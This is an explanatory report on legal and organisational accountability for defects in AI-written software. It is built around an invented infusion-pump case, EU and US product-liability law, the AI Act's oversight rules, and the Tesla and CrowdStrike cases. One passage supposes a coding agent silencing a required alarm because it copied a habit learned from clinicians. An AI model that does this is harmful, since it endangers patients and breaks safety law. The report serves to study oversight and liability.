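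The supplier has the weakest connection to this harm. It would be more responsible if it had concealed a known fault or replaced the model without telling its customers. The financial liability of the supplier and the manufacturer is a separate legal question. Investigators should also talk to the writer of the specification and the engineer who built the simulator, neither of whom is in the table.

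### Reporting without blame

Investigators can answer the four questions only if people tell them what they knew, and people have less reason to be frank if they could lose their jobs for telling the truth. The simplest form of blame-free reporting is a promise that people who report a mistake or a near miss will not be punished for it. The NTSB follows a related principle by not assigning fault, and US law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages.

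The Tempe crash shows the limits of such protection. The operator told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. Both statements conflicted with the records. The police were investigating at the same time, and a rule about civil suits did not protect her from prosecution. Nobody can tell whether she would have given a different account if she had been promised broader protection.

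Uber also encouraged its operators to report themselves and each other. But reporting a colleague's phone use could get that colleague dismissed, and after the company cut each crew to one operator, no colleague was in the car to see it.

If one infusion in 2,000 restarts at the wrong rate, the updated pumps produce about 37 wrong rates a week and one serious harm about every 19 days. If nurses report one wrong rate in five, the manufacturer receives about seven reports in the first full week and can act before a serious harm is likely. If they report one in 50, it receives about three in a month. A nurse who finds a pump running at the wrong rate may suspect that she mistyped it herself, so reporting it can feel like admitting a mistake. A promise that the report will not count against her could make the difference between one wrong rate in 50 being reported and one in five.

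Legal protection for reports disadvantages injured people most. A family that cannot use an investigator's report in court has to establish the same facts again at its own expense. A careless organisation might also treat reporting as an amnesty and keep reporting the same mistake. Existing schemes therefore limit the protection. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

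Htin proposes requiring companies that use AI to report serious failures, and perhaps near misses, to a central database. Once a type of failure appeared there, other developers would have a duty to guard against it and could no longer claim ignorance. Such disclosure makes organisations more accountable because it fixes the date from which they should have known about the failure.

The pump manufacturer can apply the same reasoning inside the company. It should protect the nurse who reports a wrong rate and the engineer who admits misreading the specification. This protection should cover only what people volunteer, so the original logs should stay available to the injured patient's family. The test team's request in September was also a kind of report, and the team should be protected for making it, but the executive who received it and did nothing should not be.

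## What the law requires of manufacturers, approvers and tool suppliers

Under product liability law, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if nobody at the company was careless. The family of the patient who received too much painkiller in the invented case therefore does not have to show who was most to blame. Other laws set out when the manufacturer must alert a regulator and what human oversight it must make possible. Its contracts largely determine whether it can recover any of the cost from the supplier of its AI tools.

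### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which also make manufacturers liable without fault.

The family's claim falls under the old rules if version 7.3.0 of the pump software reached the wards in November 2026, and under the new rules if the hospital bought the pump new in January 2027 with that version installed. The directive's articles do not settle which rules apply to a pump sold in 2022 and updated in 2027. The pump itself is an old product, but a lawyer could argue that the new software version is a separate product first supplied in 2027.

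The directive expressly counts software as a product. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), this applies however the software is supplied, including as a cloud service, but source code alone counts as information, not a product. Free open-source software developed outside a business is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a pump may still be liable for the pump.

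In law, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Engineers use the word "defect" differently. D3, the untraced test, does not make the pump legally defective, but a pump that works exactly as designed can be legally defective if the design is unsafe. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, foreseeable use, any recall and the needs of the people the product is intended for.

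Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospital cannot use it to recover its own losses. The patient can claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. Claimants have three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

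A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after it sold the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause is within its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. If the pump's maker holds back the update, it may therefore still have to compensate patients harmed by the alarm fault in the old version.

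### Proving the claim

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. This would be difficult for a family with no access to the software, so the directive lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

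The court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence it was required to disclose
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If a defect is established and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

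For the bolus fault, the pump's log would show that the nurse set 4 millilitres an hour and that the pump went back to 10. That looks like an obvious malfunction, and an overdose is a typical result. The family would not need to know that a coding agent had misread the specification. A claim over D1, the frozen display, would be harder because D2, the timestamp defect, can hide the evidence. That family would probably need disclosure to learn about the two defects.

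The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The legal standard is objective, so the manufacturer cannot use this defence just because its own simulator missed the bolus fault. A test that changed the rate before giving the bolus would have found it.

A third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. If a nurse overlooks a frozen display, the patient can still claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. Nurses notice 95% of freezes, which makes injuries from D1 less frequent but does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for those that occur.

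### How the record of an accepted defect could be used

A claimant would request documents like the release record for D1. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* describes the German draft's disclosure rules as covering design records, testing materials and monitoring data. A court could also order a manufacturer to compile information it already holds into a new document. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that communications with a company's own lawyers are not privileged in many member states.

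The record could hurt the manufacturer by proving that it knew about D1, which would make it hard to argue that the defect was undiscoverable. If the restriction on blood-pressure drugs failed, a claimant's lawyer would certainly quote the nurse's written objection.

The record could also help the manufacturer, because it shows that every ward received a warning and that hospitals were told where not to use the update. The court must take instructions into account. If the patient's injury had another cause, the test results might help the manufacturer rebut a presumption. The comparison between shipping and waiting is less certain to help. The directive gives a company no defence for choosing the less harmful of two options, although a judge could consider the comparison among "all circumstances".

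A manufacturer that decided to write less down would have trouble showing what it had warned about and why. If it withheld a record that did exist, the court would presume a defect. The directive also removes one reason to delay a repair, because releasing a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective. The court may, however, consider a recall.

Liability can push a company towards the safer choice, but only if injured people claim. Suppose each successful claim costs £2 million. If every harmed patient claimed successfully, shipping with D1 for three months would have an expected cost of £25,000 (0.0125 × £2 million), and waiting would have an expected cost of £200,000 (0.1 × £2 million) because of the old alarm fault. But if only one in ten patients harmed by the alarm fault claimed, while everyone harmed by D1 did because the wards had been warned about it, the expected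 cost of waiting would fall to £20,000. Waiting would then be slightly cheaper for the company than shipping, although it would be expected to harm eight times as many patients.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In the summer, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known public progress. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in early November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Reed Smith gives the date and number of the Lithuanian act, so its list is probably more accurate.

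Germany published its new product liability act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). At least four countries have now published such acts. German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers and software providers, but those third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets.

In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The court would apply existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as possible.

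National laws will also differ. Finland plans to keep denying manufacturers the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany keeps the defence except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden propose to help claimants who have difficulty proving their case, even if the difficulty is not "excessive". Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this.

The directive does not apply in Great Britain. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and its final report is due in late 2027. Northern Ireland must adopt the EU rules under its post-Brexit arrangements, but Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there by September 2026.

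### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

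- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it and bring it to a safe stop.

Article 26 adds that deployers must give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

For the invented pump with a learned model for predicting blocked lines, the manufacturer would be the provider, the hospital the deployer and a nurse the overseer. The nurse would need to know that the model misses 13% of blockages in small children, and have a way to check the line without waiting for an alarm. Telling nurses about automation bias might achieve little on its own. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants left most silent defects in place despite a warning about the supplied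 checks.

None of this covers the coding agent that wrote version 7.3.0. The agent is a development tool, and the pump it helped to build contains no AI. The AI Act does not list software development as a high-risk use, so a manufacturer can comply fully with Article 14 even if nobody has read the code the agent wrote.

The high-risk rules also have new start dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that they now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A manufacturer already selling a blockage model in July 2028 could therefore keep selling the same design without meeting Article 14.

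The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows the term "safety component". According to its recitals, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A pump's blockage alarm would meet that description, but a model in the same pump that only helps nurses plan their rounds would not.

Article 14 may never apply directly to pumps. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) points to a pending revision of the medical device rules as the main place to settle how those rules fit with the AI Act. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the Commission's proposal would move devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply by default. The Commission could still apply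 particular requirements through a further legal act.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and to show that someone's fault had led to a harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal. The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to the European Association of Private International Law's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

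Those who cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive therefore depend on national rules about fault. They include companies that lose money because of faulty AI-written software, and people harmed by an AI system that its developer was still testing.

The withdrawal remains controversial. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the rules to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly imposes duties on companies and lets authorities fine them. It cannot replace liability rules because it does not give an injured person a general right to compensation.

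### Known security flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a stricter rule for security flaws than safety law has for most other defects. Manufacturers may not put connected products on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could use under practical conditions. A manufacturer cannot justify keeping such a flaw by arguing that the rest of the update does more good than harm. It can still argue that nobody could exploit the flaw in practice, so compliance depends heavily on who makes that judgement and how well they support it.

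This rule applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a correction becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. The reporting duties also cover products sold before the main rules start.

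Medical devices, motor vehicles, certified aviation products and marine equipment are exempt from the Act because they have their own rules. The pump is therefore exempt, but the shutdown controller of a chemical plant would generally be covered. If that controller did not comply with the rule on known vulnerabilities and someone was hurt in a resulting attack, a court could also presume it defective under the Product Liability Directive.

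### Known defects in American courts

In the United States, most claims for injury fall under state law. For negligence, the claimant must show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Judge Learned Hand gave a famous formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

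*B* < *P* × *L*

The on-screen reminder about D1 would cost £50,000 and prevent harm worth £15,000. Leaving it out is not negligent under Hand's formula, but the British ALARP test probably requires the manufacturer to pay for it. American juries rarely decide by arithmetic, though, and a company that knew about a defect may have trouble persuading them that it was careful.

In a product liability claim, the claimant can argue that the pump departed from its intended design, that the design was unsafe, or that the warnings were inadequate. For an unsafe design, many states ask whether a reasonable alternative existed. D1 is vulnerable on this question because, if the freeze comes from the new large-digit display, the manufacturer had already built and sold an alternative in the old display. The manufacturer could reply that switching back would have taken time and left the alarm fault in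 place meanwhile.

Manufacturers of devices such as pumps can often meet their duty to warn by warning clinicians, even if the patient never sees the warning. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. Infusion pumps usually reach the market through a less demanding review, which gives manufacturers much weaker protection from such claims.

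Knowledge of a defect also matters for punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. There was evidence that Ford's managers knew of the danger and could have reduced it cheaply, but put off the changes to save money. A release decision is easier to defend if the record shows that the release authority weighed one group of patients' safety against another's, and not safety against profit. The authority should therefore leave what a delay would cost the company out of the safety comparison, and state separately whether that cost influenced the decision.

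### Reporting deadlines

Companies must report some defects whether or not anybody sues.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety | The manufacturer determines that a defect is related to safety | 5 working days |
| FDA, ordinary report | The manufacturer learns that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if repeated | 30 days |
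| FDA, urgent report | The manufacturer learns that an event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | 5 working days |
| FDA, correction or removal | The manufacturer starts the work to reduce a risk to health | 10 working days |
| EU medical devices | The manufacturer learns of a serious incident | 15 days, or less for deaths and serious public health threats |

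If American hospitals are affected, the restriction and rollback for the bolus fault would probably trigger both the urgent FDA report and the report on corrections. D1 can also require a report, even if it never hurts anyone. When a nurse reports a frozen display that could cause serious injury if it happened again, the manufacturer has 30 days to report it. The manufacturer has this duty even if it accepted the defect before release.

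The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by how dangerous the product is. Companies carry out most recalls voluntarily, though the FDA can order one. Correcting a device's software on the hospital ward can count as a recall.

The five days in the rule for vehicles start when the manufacturer determines that a safety defect exists, so a company might delay reporting by keeping the problem "under investigation". American regulators and courts have said that a manufacturer cannot postpone its duty to report by ignoring facts that should have led it to conclude there was a defect. In 2014 General Motors agreed to pay a $35 million penalty for reporting a faulty ignition switch too late. People inside the company had known about problems with the switch for years.

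### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's February 2022 recall shows that a regulator can treat a deliberate design choice as a defect. From October 2020, Tesla's test version of "Full Self-Driving" let cars through some junctions with stop signs on every approach without stopping completely. It did so only if the car was moving at no more than 5.6 miles an hour, every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

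Tesla had designed the software to roll through some stop signs without stopping fully, as many human drivers do. But state traffic laws require a full stop, and NHTSA raised the matter with Tesla at meetings in January 2022. Tesla then recalled nearly 54,000 vehicles and disabled the feature with a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, said there had been no safety issue.

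A test comparing the software with its specification would have passed every rolling stop. The specification itself was defective, because someone had decided that breaking a traffic law was acceptable when the road looked clear. A release authority therefore cannot assume that software has no legal defect just because it behaves as intended. The same applies when a coding agent copies an illegal habit it learned from people, such as silencing a required alarm because clinicians usually do.

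### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

Different rules apply to business losses. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed its computers in July 2024. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October, claiming more than $500 million in losses. CrowdStrike blamed the slow recovery on Delta's own systems and argued that their contract limited any damages.

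Contracts between companies often cap compensation for ordinary carelessness. In Georgia, such caps generally do not apply to gross negligence, a much more serious lack of care. Delta therefore argued that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault. It also claimed computer trespass, saying it had never authorised the update.

In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed both claims to proceed, along with a narrower version of Delta's fraud claim. She decided only that Delta's allegations could support these claims if true, not that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. Still, the ruling suggests that skipping an easy and obvious test can put a contractual limit on liability at risk. Passing 12 automated tests would be a weak defence for a software company that never tried the update on a working machine.

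Delta could not have used the EU's new directive for these losses. It is a company, and its losses were commercial.

### Where the AI supplier stands

Suppliers of AI models usually pass most of the risk to their customers by contract. In 2025, the standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic included a warning that outputs could be wrong, and generally limited liability to about what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. If the pump's maker pays £60,000 a year for its coding agent and owes an injured patient £2 million, it could recover at most 3% of the compensation under such a cap. Large customers may negotiate better terms.

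A contract cannot limit the patient's claims under the EU directive, since the patient never agreed to the contract. Any claim the patient has against an AI supplier depends on what that supplier provided.

A learned model that the manufacturer buys and builds into the pump is a component. If a defect in the model makes the pump defective, the patient can claim full compensation from either company. The supplier has a defence if the fault lies in the pump's design or in the manufacturer's instructions. The company that pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law, but their contract may limit it. If the supplier is a small business, the manufacturer can agree in advance not to recover anything from it.

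A coding agent is harder to classify because it stays with the manufacturer and only the code it writes goes into the pump. The agent is itself software, so a patient might argue that it was a defective product and caused the injury. The supplier would reply that a general tool with a warning to check its output is as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. It would add that the phrase "the previous value" was ambiguous, and that the manufacturer reviewed the code, tested it and chose to use it. On these facts the supplier would probably have the better argument. Its position would be weaker if it had sold the agent specifically for medical software and hidden a known fault.

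American law is also unsettled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. The parties later agreed to settle. The ruling makes it easier to argue that an AI system is a product, but it concerned harm to someone who used the chatbot. The patient on the pump never used the coding agent, and several people had the chance to correct its code before it reached the ward.

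Medical device manufacturers must also validate the software they use in their quality systems, in proportion to the risk. This requirement is in ISO 13485, an international standard that the FDA's quality rules have incorporated since February 2026. It plausibly covers an AI reviewer whose reports support a release. The duty belongs to the pump's maker, even though the supplier knows far more about how the model works.

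Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That framework would not cover the more ordinary case of a coding agent that introduces an error into a pump's software.

### Legal duties of the approver

The EU directive makes companies such as manufacturers and importers liable, so a patient would not normally use it against the employee who signed the release. But approvers have legal duties of their own. Under the EU's medical device rules, a manufacturer must have at least one qualified person responsible for regulatory compliance, who ensures that devices are properly checked before release. The company may not disadvantage this person for doing the job properly, which gives them some protection if they refuse a release when a manager is pressing to meet a deadline.

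American law can be harsher. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse. The same federal statute also covers medical devices. Under it, a senior officer who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so can be convicted without proof that they knew of it. An officer who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence. The executive who refused the pump's test team four more weeks would struggle to use that defence, and the director who approved the release might too.

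### Does the law provide time for oversight?

Ben Green criticizes human oversight policies for asking people to do what they generally cannot, and his criticism applies to much of this law. Article 14 requires that a person can understand and stop an AI system, and Article 26 requires that the person has training and support. Neither article sets a maximum workload or requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches. A hospital could assign one trained nurse to watch the alarms of 60 pumps and claim to have complied with both. The 2026 amendments also softened the duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that their employees had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they must take measures to support that understanding.

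Defenders of the law can argue that no legislature could set a sensible limit for every product. A cap of 300 lines of code an hour would be too high for a dosing routine and too low for a list of drug names. The AI Act requires oversight to be effective, and a regulator could decide that the nurse with 60 pumps lacks the necessary support. Liability without fault also puts pressure on manufacturers, because one that saves money on reviewers still pays for the injuries that result.

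This answer works better for large, visible harms than for rare ones. If the family of a patient harmed by D1 never recognises the cause, nobody claims compensation, and the company saves the cost of the reviewer without paying for the injury. A regulator also cannot object until it learns that the reviewer was overloaded, which may happen only after an accident.

Lawmakers could require manufacturers to show that their oversight works, rather than set a fixed workload. The pump's manufacturer, for example, could give the regulator the signer's weekly workload and results from trials with planted faults. A manufacturer that increased the workload would have to repeat the trials. The trials would cost money. Some companies would also plant faults that are easy to find, so the regulator would need to inspect the faults as well as the score.
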